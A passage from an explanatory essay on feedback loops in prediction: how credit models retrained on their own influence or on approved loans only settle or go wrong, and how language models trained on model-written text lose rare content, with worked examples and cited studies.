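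Suppose *b* is 1.5, so that each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds 1.5 points to the default rate. Two types of borrower have *s* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.08. Without a penalty, a prediction of 10% for the safer type leads to a default rate of 19%, which rises to 32.5% and then 52.8% in the next two rounds. With *δ* = 1, the predictions settle. In the table, the lender initially ranks the two types in the wrong order.

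| Round | Safer type: predicted | Safer type: defaults | Riskier type: predicted | Riskier type: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 34.0% | 5.0% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 29.5% | 7.8% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 23.6% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 21.7% | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| Limit | 8.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 32.0% |

At the start, the safer type defaults more than twice as often as the riskier one because it pays a higher price. From round 4 on, the lender ranks the two types correctly, and each prediction converges to exactly twice the stable signal.

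Hardt's example is an online platform where clicks depend 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up favouring quality. Since a platform needs only a ranking, it can rescale all its scores to a fixed total size after each round instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that rescaling works however strong the positive feedback is, but it can be slow. At 90%, his measure of the distance from the right ranking shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so it takes 22 rounds to guarantee a 90% reduction. For a lender that rebuilds its model every two years, that is 44 years.

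In the lending example, the order stays the same because both types react equally to their predictions. Suppose instead that the safer type has less money to spare, so its *b* is 1.8 and the riskier type's is 1. With the same penalty, the predictions settle at 20% for the safer type and 8% for the riskier one. Hardt extends the convergence result to uneven feedback, but his guarantee for the ranking holds only if feedback doesn't change the direction of the stable signal, and here it does. Lenders have some reason to expect uneven feedback, because people with less income find a higher payment harder to absorb.

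The straight-line formula can also give default rates above 100%. Hardt shows that the same calculation works for log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs, and probabilities calculated this way always stay between 0 and 1.

### How large the penalty should be

Modellers usually add penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits how far predictions can raise the outcomes they predict. The table shows where the two types settle under different penalties.

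| Penalty *δ* | Predicted risk (safer, riskier) | Actual default rate (safer, riskier) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16%, 32% | 28%, 56% |
| 1 | 8%, 16% | 16%, 32% |
| 1.5 | 4%, 8% | 10%, 20% |
| 3 | 1.6%, 3.2% | 6.4%, 12.8% |

When *δ* equals *b*, the predictions equal the stable signal, which is the default rates that would occur if the model had no influence. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, reach a similar result for linear regression when feedback is below 1 and each feature has its own feedback strength. They find that the best penalty is proportional to the average strength. It cancels the feedback exactly if the strengths are all equal and the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Otherwise, some error remains. With uncorrelated features, that error is approximately the variance of the feedback strengths, because one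 penalty can't correct several different effects.

Cyffers and colleagues judge each model on a population that no model has influenced, so that a model can't score well by making people more predictable. But a lender also has to care about the people it lends to, and at *δ* = 1.5 their default rates are two and a half times the predictions.

The best penalty also depends on how much data the lender has. When there are more features than cases, self-reinforcing feedback makes the best penalty larger if the outcomes have little noise and smaller if they are noisy. In both cases, feedback lowers the best achievable error because it strengthens the signal in scarce data.

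The researchers checked these results on house prices and law students' grades. They added the feedback themselves because they knew of no dataset that contains a real shift caused by feedback. As the feedback got stronger, the best penalty and the error both rose with 4,000 cases per round, but both fell with only 100 law students per round.

They also trained a neural network on GiveMeSomeCredit, a public set of credit records. People whom the previous model would have turned down could copy some features from another person in the data, and a higher probability of copying meant stronger feedback. Raising this probability caused a sharp drop in accuracy. A penalty on large weights reduced the drop, and the best penalty was larger when copying was more likely. This suggests that a lender expecting applicants to game its model should use a larger penalty than the one that performs best in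 ordinary tests on old loans. How much larger is uncertain because the applicants' response was simulated.

### Why a lender needs the levels

A lender that charges everyone the same price and approves a fixed number of people can choose them from a ranking by risk, but one that prices loans by risk needs to know how many borrowers will default. Suppose it lends each borrower $100 and loses $85 on each default. To break even on borrowers with an 8% risk, it has to gain $7.39 from each one who repays. If 16% of them default, as in the limit above, it loses an average of $7.39 per loan.

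In *Goodness-of-fit for discrete-choice models of borrower default*, Hall recommends comparing predicted and actual default rates in each segment. The penalized model would fail this check because it predicts half the true rate for both types. Under EBA guidelines, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Credit Pricing*, banks should match the expected return on each loan to its risk as far as possible, and report and justify significant lending below cost.

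Correcting the predictions doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the penalty that was keeping the loop stable. If the lender sees 16% of the safer type default and raises its prediction to 16%, the higher price pushes defaults to 28%. Raising the prediction again, to 28%, pushes defaults to 46%.

In this example, no price would cover the losses. If the lender prices each loan to break even at its predicted risk, the true default rate is always higher than predicted, because each point of predicted risk adds 1.5 points of defaults. The lender would do better to change the loan, perhaps by making it smaller, or to stop lending. A lender that checked only whether the model ranked borrowers correctly would have no reason to do either.

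The lender might be able to work out the levels from its own retraining. In the first table, the safer type's prediction falls by 3 points in round 1 and by 2.25 points in round 2. The ratio of these changes, 0.75, equals *b*/(1 + *δ*), so *b* is 1.5. The first default rate then gives a stable signal of 34% − 1.5 × 20% = 4%. Hardt shows that the same approach works with many parameters if the lender has seen enough different changes. This would be cheaper than the pricing experiments that other methods need, but it works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a recession raised defaults in round 2, the lender would misjudge how borrowers respond to its prices.

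### When a type of applicant disappears

Hardt's theorem holds however much the model changes the number of applicants of each type, provided that no type disappears from the data. A fixed cutoff violates this condition. Suppose the lender in the first table refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. It refuses the safer type from the beginning because that prediction starts at 20%, so it never sees the outcomes that would have lowered the prediction to 14.8% by round 2. It keeps lending to the riskier type, whose prediction rises each round and passes 15% in round 9. After that, it lends to nobody and gets no new data to correct either prediction.

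A type of borrower can also disappear from the data without any refusals. In the loan market that Gao and colleagues simulate, higher rates drive away safer borrowers. If they all left, the lender's records would contain no evidence about them, just as if it had refused them all.

Farina and Perdomo's randomized mixtures handle strong feedback without assuming a limit on how people respond. But the method also learns from data that include an outcome for each person. If a lender applied it only to accepted loans, the mixture would be stable only for those loans.

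### Stable on accepts and wrong for everyone else

Valdrighi and colleagues add missing outcomes to the theory of performative prediction. In their two-point example, explained earlier, a lender that retrains on approved applicants keeps rejecting 90% of all applicants, although everyone would repay and nobody reacts to the model. The lender wouldn't notice the mistake because it can compute losses only for the applicants it approves. In this version, the model's single weight, *w*, can be anything from 0 to 5. For someone who repays, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^−*w*) among the approved 10% and log(1 + e^*w*) among the rest.

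The loss on accepted loans keeps falling as the weight *w* rises, so a single retraining moves *w* to 5, the top of its allowed range. The loss across all applicants is lowest when *w* is 0, the bottom of that range.

| Weight | Loss on the accepted loans | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the right model) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 (after retraining on accepts) | 0.007 | 4.507 |

Retraining again leaves the weight at 5, so the model passes the usual check for stability, and its loss on the lender's books is close to zero.

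### A worst-case loss for rejects

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on everyone, with a pessimistic loss for the applicants whose outcomes are missing. They call this robust repeated risk minimization. It works as follows:

1. For each rejected applicant, set a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the chance of repaying.
2. Work out the model's loss if the applicant defaults, ℓ₀, and how much that loss would change if the applicant repaid instead, Δ. The expected loss is ℓ₀ plus the chance of repaying times Δ, so its highest possible value is at one of the two limits.
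3. Replace that highest value with a smooth formula that is always slightly above it: ℓ₀ + log(e^(*l*Δ) + e^(*u*Δ)).
4. Add these losses to the ordinary losses on accepted loans, find the model with the lowest total, deploy it, and repeat.

The smooth formula keeps the strong convexity that the convergence theorem requires. Training with it has the same effect as giving each rejected applicant a fractional label between *l* and *u*. The method therefore resembles fuzzy augmentation, but the fraction comes from these limits instead of the old model's prediction.

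In the two-point example, suppose the lender knows nothing about the rejects, so that *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. The weight then settles at about 0.105 instead of 5, and the estimated chance that a reject would repay rises from under 1% to 47%. That is much closer to the truth but still below the 50% this lender requires, so it keeps refusing nine applicants in ten. If it knew that at least 20% of the rejects would repay, the weight would fall to 0 and it would approve everyone.

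Approving everyone on that evidence is risky. The "worst case" refers to the model's prediction error, and the lender could lose money if only 20% repaid. But the lender would then have everyone's outcomes to use in the next round of retraining.

### The error bound

The bound starts from the difference between one robust retraining and one retraining with every outcome known. For logistic regression, the distance between the two resulting models is at most

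(*R*/*γ*) × the average over all applicants of (*u* − *l*), counting accepts as zero,

where *R* is the largest size of any applicant's features and *γ* is the strong convexity constant from the 2020 theorem. If retraining with all outcomes would shrink distances by a factor *η* below 1 each round, the robust version ends up within that one-round distance, divided by 1 − *η*, of the true stable model.

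For example, if a lender refuses 30% of applicants, the limits on their chance of repaying are 10 percentage points apart on average, *R* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5, then one round can be off by at most 0.06. If *η* is 0.2, the long-run error is at most 0.075. The error can come from refusing many applicants, wide limits or strong feedback, and each increases the error caused by the others.

The models could keep changing within the distance the bound allows and never settle, because the limits can jump between similar applicants and make the worst-case loss uneven. The bound may also be loose. In the simulation below, the strong convexity came from a penalty with a weight of 0.01, and dividing by such a small number makes the bound very large.

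### Where the limits come from

The lender can narrow the limits by assuming that similar people have similar chances of repaying. A constant, *L*, caps how fast the chance can change as the features change. Suppose borrowers with a score of 60 repay 85% of the time and the chance changes by at most 2 percentage points for each point of score. An applicant with a score of 55 then has a 75% to 95% chance of repaying. At a score of 20, the limits are 5% and 100%, so the assumption barely narrows them.

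The lender uses the tightest limits that any past borrower implies, including borrowers whom earlier models approved. As later models accept new kinds of applicants, the limits can tighten and never loosen. But if the cutoff never moves, old loans add no information about people further away.

Groups defined by a yes-or-no feature are harder, because there are no borrowers partway between them. If the example lender assumes that a short file changes the chance of repaying by at most 15 percentage points, it can estimate that its short-file applicants have a 75% to 100% chance of repaying. Its break-even point of 85% lies inside that range, so it still can't tell whether to lend to them.

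### A simulated lending test

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each simulation ran for 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants per round, and they repeated it with ten random seeds. The lender used logistic regression and approved anyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying. The model's training objective also included a term that pushed it to give Black and white applicants similar average scores.

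Each model changed people's credit scores in proportion to their predicted chance of repaying, so even refused applicants' scores moved a little. Scores rose for people whose actual chance of repaying was above 50% and fell for everyone else. In the main setting, a person with an actual chance of 90% and a predicted chance of 80% gained 16 points. Valdrighi and colleagues chose a smooth rule because a response that depends on a cutoff can break the condition that the convergence theorem relies on.

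They compared the robust method with five others:

- **Oracle:** retraining with every applicant's outcome, which no real lender has.
- **Accepts only:** retraining on the loans that the last model approved.
- **Affine risk minimization:** retraining on accepted loans from the last three rounds. This adapts a method that Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence*, designed to make retraining settle faster.
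- **Expectation-maximization:** guessing the missing outcomes, refitting the model and repeating.
- **Doubly robust estimation:** combining a model of the outcomes with weights for the chance of acceptance.

The robust method's loss was close to the oracle's, averaging 0.336 on the population it produced. Among the methods without full outcomes, its models ended up closest to the oracle's stable model. The gap between the upper and lower limits on rejected applicants' chances of repaying soon narrowed to about 10 percentage points, and later to about 8.

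Training on three rounds of loans gave almost the same results as training on one. Farina and Perdomo's work suggests that keeping data from old loans steadies a lender's models when they swing back and forth, but in this test that data couldn't make up for the missing outcomes of people whom every model had refused. Doubly robust estimation diverged, perhaps because it needs overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which a cutoff rules out.

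Although expectation-maximization ended up some distance from the stable model, its loss matched the oracle's in the two settings with stronger feedback. A lender that cares only about average loss might therefore do about as well with a method that needs no limits.

The test favored methods that extend the trend among accepted applicants to rejected ones. At the end, the average limits on the rejected applicants' chance of repaying were about 16% and 24%, so most of them were bad risks by the lender's 50% standard. The simulation had no group like the example lender's short-file applicants, whom the model wrongly refuses, so it can't show whether the robust method would lead to such applicants being approved again.

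In a second experiment, the model also changed people's chance of repaying. The more weight it put on credit scores, the harder borrowers worked to repay. The robust method again came close to the oracle's loss and was nearest to its stable model, while training on accepts alone gave a higher loss. This is the study's closest match to real lending, where outcomes are missing and the lender also changes its borrowers. But here the lender also had to know how strongly borrowers would respond, and to estimate repayment separately under each past model.

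### Learning the constant from random approvals

A lender that uses a strict cutoff can't estimate the constant *L* from accepted loans, because they contain no evidence about how fast repayment changes below the cutoff. In the main tests, Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the true value, 0.15. They then tested it with wrong values and with a value estimated from random approvals.

| Value of *L* used | Average loss | Distance from the stable model |
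|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (half the true value) | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | 0.336 | 0.187 |
| 0.15 (true value) | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 0.1875 | 0.336 | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated from 2,000 random approvals) | 0.337 | 0.363 |

The average loss hardly changed. Values that were too small gave models closer to the stable one because they tightened the limits. However, those limits may exclude some applicants' true chances of repaying, and then the error bound no longer holds. A value that is too large is safer because the bound still holds and is only wider, so an expert who knows the market could supply a generous upper limit without knowing the exact figure.

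A lender without such an expert can approve some applicants at random. Valdrighi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the outcomes of randomly approved loans and took a cautious upper estimate of *L*. The average estimate fell from 0.457 with 200 loans to 0.331 with 1,000, 0.287 with 2,000 and 0.207 with 10,000. The researchers assumed that repayment follows a logistic curve, which was not quite true in the simulation, so they treat the estimates as a rule of thumb.

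Random approvals can also make an assumption about *L* unnecessary for common kinds of applicants. Of 2,000 randomly approved applicants at the example lender, about 400 would have short files. If 90% of them repaid, the lender would know their repayment rate to within about 3 percentage points, enough to see that they are worth lending to. *L* would be more useful for rarer kinds of applicants, with only a handful of loans in the random sample, and in later rounds if the lender can't afford to keep approving people at random.

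## Language models trained on their own output

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. It writes by drawing one token after another from its own predictions. People publish some of this writing, and developers collect it when they gather text for the next model. Later models therefore learn partly from earlier models' predictions, much as a credit model does when a lender trains it on guessed outcomes. Researchers call data produced by a model synthetic data, and they call the loss of quality or variety over repeated rounds of training on it model collapse.

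### How rare content disappears

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the basic mechanism with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2, and then reweights the die to match those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss a given number 16% of the time and miss at least one number 73% of the time. Further rounds can remove more numbers but can't bring any back, so the die eventually shows the same number every time.

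Text loses rare content in the same way. Suppose a fact appears once in a training set, and each new model generates facts with probabilities that exactly match their frequencies in its training data. If each model writes a training set of the same size for the next, there is a 37% chance that the fact is missing after one round and about an 84% chance after ten. Common facts survive much longer because they appear many times in each set.

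Averaging over many such experiments would hide the problem. Each number on the die is equally likely to be the last one left, so the average of many reweighted dice still looks fair. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages are therefore a poor guide for a developer, who goes through the process only once.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, treat finite samples as the main source of error and describe two others. A model may be too simple to represent its data, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Both errors would remain even with unlimited data.

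### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on a standard set of Wikipedia text. They then gave it each 64-token passage from that set and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset, had it write its own, and repeated this for nine generations.

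A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts each token about as well as a guess among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better. On real text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. The paper also gives 34 for the first model, so it is unclear exactly how much the model worsened. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

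In a second version, every round's data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference. Generating text by searching for the most likely continuations, instead of drawing them at random, probably sped up the collapse in both versions, because it favours common phrases from the start.

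Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image generators from scratch. When each new model learned only from images made by earlier models, the generated faces became less realistic and less varied within five generations. Adding the same real photographs to each round of training slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Adding new real images in every round gave a better result. With enough of them, the models' quality settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. The main evidence comes from handwritten digits and simulated bell curves, which are much simpler than faces or text.

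### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues threw away most or all of the earlier data after each round. But on the web, old pages stay online when new ones appear, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories. After each round, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original set contained. When these stories replaced the previous data, the next model got worse at predicting the original stories. When the researchers added them to the previous data instead, later models did as well as the first or better.

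When the researchers replaced the data but let the synthetic set grow to the size of the accumulated pool, performance still fell, though more slowly, so pool size was only part of the explanation.

They also calculated the effect for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Each round of synthetic data adds the same amount of random noise. If new data replace the old, the squared error grows by one unit per round. If data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pool when they enter it, so their noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

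| Round | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result beyond linear regression.

Accumulation preserved average performance better than detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a generator of face images, the error rose slowly even though they kept all the data. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but finer ones such as glasses seemed to disappear.

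### When the synthetic data contain a lasting error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They study linear regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data from a source with a systematic error. When there are many more examples than features, the model's squared error is approximately

*σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *σ*² is the noise in the data, *d* the number of features, *n* the number of examples, *p* the synthetic share and *c*² the squared error of the synthetic source. The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second does not. A developer who keeps adding data in the same proportions eventually stops making progress, and the paper warns that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough.

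If *σ*² and *c*² both equal 1 in the formula, a 1% synthetic share adds an error of 0.0001. For a model with 100 features, ordinary noise causes a larger error than that until the model has a million examples. A small synthetic share therefore does little harm while the error from noise is much larger.

This result is compatible with the accumulation result because the two papers assume different sources of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that a model's errors come from noise and would shrink if every round had more data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic source's error stays fixed however much data it produces. Real language models probably have both kinds of error.

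Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small language models on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. When a moderate share of the stories was synthetic, the models improved more slowly as data was added. The researchers expected progress to stop eventually, but it had not stopped by the end of the experiment.

### How fast human text corrects a model

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt applies his result on strong feedback to language models, with human text as the stable signal. Let *P\** be the true distribution of the next token after a given passage, and *Pₜ* the model's prediction in round *t*. Earlier models wrote a share *λ* of each round's training text, and people wrote the rest. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the mixture:

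*Pₜ₊₁* = (1 − *λ*)*P\** + *λPₜ*.

Subtracting *P\** from both sides gives

*Pₜ₊₁* − *P\** = *λ*(*Pₜ* − *P\**),

so the gap between the model and the truth shrinks by the factor *λ* in every round. Suppose people continue a certain passage with a particular word 10% of the time, while the first model gives it only 2%. If models write 90% of the text, the next model gives the word 2.8%, and after ten rounds the figure is 7.2%. About 35% of the original gap is left.

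| Share of each round's text written by models | Gap left after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The human share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap still closes. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes.

The correction is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data, because each round's new human text becomes a smaller part of the total. Hardt shows that the gap then shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds, with an exponent equal in size to the human share of the newly added text. If people write 10% of each addition and the initial pool is as large as one addition, about 81% of the gap is left after ten rounds. Halving the gap takes around 1,500 rounds, compared with seven when every round uses a fresh mixture.

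Keeping old data dilutes the noise that each new synthetic batch adds, which is why it helped in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But it also preserves any error that the first models added to the training data.

Hardt's equations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. Under those assumptions a model that learns only from its own output never changes, so they can't produce collapse at all. With finite samples, every round adds new error. For the mixed loop in linear regression, the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues implies that

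new squared error = *E* + *λ*² × old squared error,

where *E* is the squared error of a model fitted to the same amount of purely real data. The old error fades at Hardt's rate, since a distance that shrinks by *λ* has a square that shrinks by *λ*². But the total settles at *E*/(1 − *λ*²) instead of zero. At 90% synthetic data that is 5.3 times *E*. At 100% the error grows by *E* in every round without end, as it does when synthetic data replace the old.

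By this formula, synthetic data can still be useful. If people write only a tenth of the data, a model trained on that tenth alone has an error of 10*E*, nearly twice the mixed loop's error. Yet when Dohmatob and colleagues ran a loop with equal shares of real and synthetic data, it did worse than training on the real half alone. One possible reason is that the formula holds only if each round adds new real data. If the developer reuses the same real sample, the loop can't gain information beyond that sample, and the synthetic data add noise. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar difference between reusing the same real images and adding new ones each round.

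### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some papers define it as average error growing without limit, some as any increase in error, and others as a loss of variety or of rare content. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues found that a measure of the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as a failure, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

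Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic loss of quality, because developers add to their data, filter it and keep the real data. For the simplest model, which the die illustrates, they estimate that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

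That estimate is for when only one outcome is left. In the same simple model, most facts that appear only once in the data would be gone after ten rounds, whatever the size of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models will lose rare content, but say nobody knows how much or how fast. They add that such losses can harm disadvantaged groups the most.

Later reviews differ mainly in emphasis. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes model collapse as "a real and theoretically grounded phenomenon". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that training loops collapse without real data, and that loops mixing real and synthetic data are safe only if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) likewise links collapse to insufficient access to natural data. Some work has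 moved on to particular harms. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines whether synthetic text changes social biases by comparing models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies with models trained repeatedly on human ones.

Researchers largely agree that models degrade in a closed loop and that enough new human data prevents this. They disagree about which situation the web resembles. The language experiments described above can't settle that because their models had at most about 200 million parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Developers also use synthetic text on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data. This need not create a loop if the text comes from a different model that learned from human writing.

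### Filtered and curated output

When developers train on model output, they usually discard bad samples or set the model to produce only its more typical ones. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and found that it kept images realistic but made them lose variety faster. If a bell curve is refitted each round to samples with 80% of its variance, about 11% of the original variance is left after ten rounds.

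A filter can also limit how much human data helps. Suppose 10% of human answers to some question are unusual but correct, and a filter wrongly discards half of the unusual answers that the model writes. With no human data, about one answer in 9,000 is unusual after ten rounds. If people write half of each round's data, the share settles at about 6.7%. Hardt's equations predict a full return to 10%, but they assume that the synthetic text is a representative sample of what the model would write. Alemohammad and colleagues likewise found in simulations that stronger bias reduced the amount of synthetic data a loop could use without harm.

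Filtering helps more when the filter uses information the model lacks. If a developer keeps only the generated programs that pass their tests, the tests supply evidence from outside the model, although they can't recover kinds of program the model no longer writes. A filter that keeps whatever the model rates highly adds no outside evidence.

Developers can also try to keep synthetic text out of training data. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a learner that receives its own past output mixed with real examples. They prove that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking (hidden marks in a model's output) and output filtering work in some settings and fail in others. Alemohammad and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify watermarks, because they are small artifacts in the data.

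### Matching the parts of the two loops

| Lending | Language models |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants with pseudo-labels | Text that earlier models wrote |
| Approving some rejected applicants at random | Adding new human text |
| Outcomes only for approved loans | Ratings only for the answers that users saw |

Pseudo-labels and synthetic text are similar enough that the same mathematics applies to both. Fuzzy augmentation leaves a logistic regression unchanged because the added rows repeat the model's own predictions, and Hardt's model does not change when all its data are synthetic, for the same reason. Parceling also adds sampling noise because it draws a definite outcome for each reject at random. Self-training resembles biased sampling because it labels only the most extreme rejects.

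Random approvals, like human text, add information that didn't come from the model. A small, steady supply of either can be enough, as it was when Chien and colleagues simulated random approvals. In Hardt's equations, even a 1% share of human text eventually closes the gap, though half the gap remains after 69 rounds.

User feedback creates a version of selective labels. Gao and colleagues study a router, a program that sends each request to one of several language models. The router learns from the responses it chooses to sample. Suppose it tries a new and better model on 20 requests, happens to get many bad answers and stops using it. It then collects no more evidence about that model, just as the example lender stopped learning about short-file applicants after 20 unlucky loans.

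### Where the parallel fails

Loan outcomes give a lender new information about borrowers, whereas text generated by a language model comes from the model's own estimates. This difference matters most for the people the lender approves. The example lender makes 800 long-file loans a month, and the typical error in its estimate of their default rate falls from about 1.1 percentage points after one month to about 0.3 points after ten months of real loans. If the lender instead replaced each month's outcomes with ones simulated by its own model, the typical error would grow to about 3.4 points over the same ten months. A lender that ignores its rejects is therefore not in a self-consuming loop, even though its model selects which borrowers it has data on.

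Whether a borrower repays depends partly on the price the lender sets, but a lender that retrains on real repayments can observe that effect. Training a language model on model output provides no such check against real outcomes.

The two loops also differ in where real data is missing. Hardt's result applies to each passage of text separately and assumes that human text makes up the same share of the data for every passage. In lending, the real data and the guesses concern different people. If the example lender adds guessed outcomes for its 200 short-file applicants to its 800 real loans, only 20% of its data is synthetic. At that share, a language model's initial gap would shrink by 96% in two rounds. But for short-file applicants the synthetic share is 100%, so their gap never closes. The total amount of real data is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy for people the lender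 refuses. A language model could have the same problem on a subject where nearly all new text comes from models.

Developers can also get human-written text from other sources. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before models wrote much of the web, and a developer can buy books or pay people to write. Lenders have no similar archive, because nobody can record the outcome of a loan that was never made. Credit bureau records help only with applicants whom another lender approved. To find out whether any other applicant would repay, the lender has to make the loan.

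Lenders can tell which of their data are real more easily than developers of language models can, because they can mark each pseudo-label and remove it later. A developer who collects text from the web often can't tell who wrote it, and Dohmatob and colleagues consider the need to separate real from synthetic data one of the main obstacles to mixing them well. A lender's missing data are also easier to define. A lender can learn whether short-file applicants are worth lending to by making a few hundred loans, but a developer has no similar estimate of how much human text would preserve everything rare.

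The resemblance between user feedback and selective labels is also limited, because a developer can send the same request to two models and have people compare the answers, using a little computing and the raters' time. A lender can't both approve and refuse the same applicant, so it has to compare groups of similar people.
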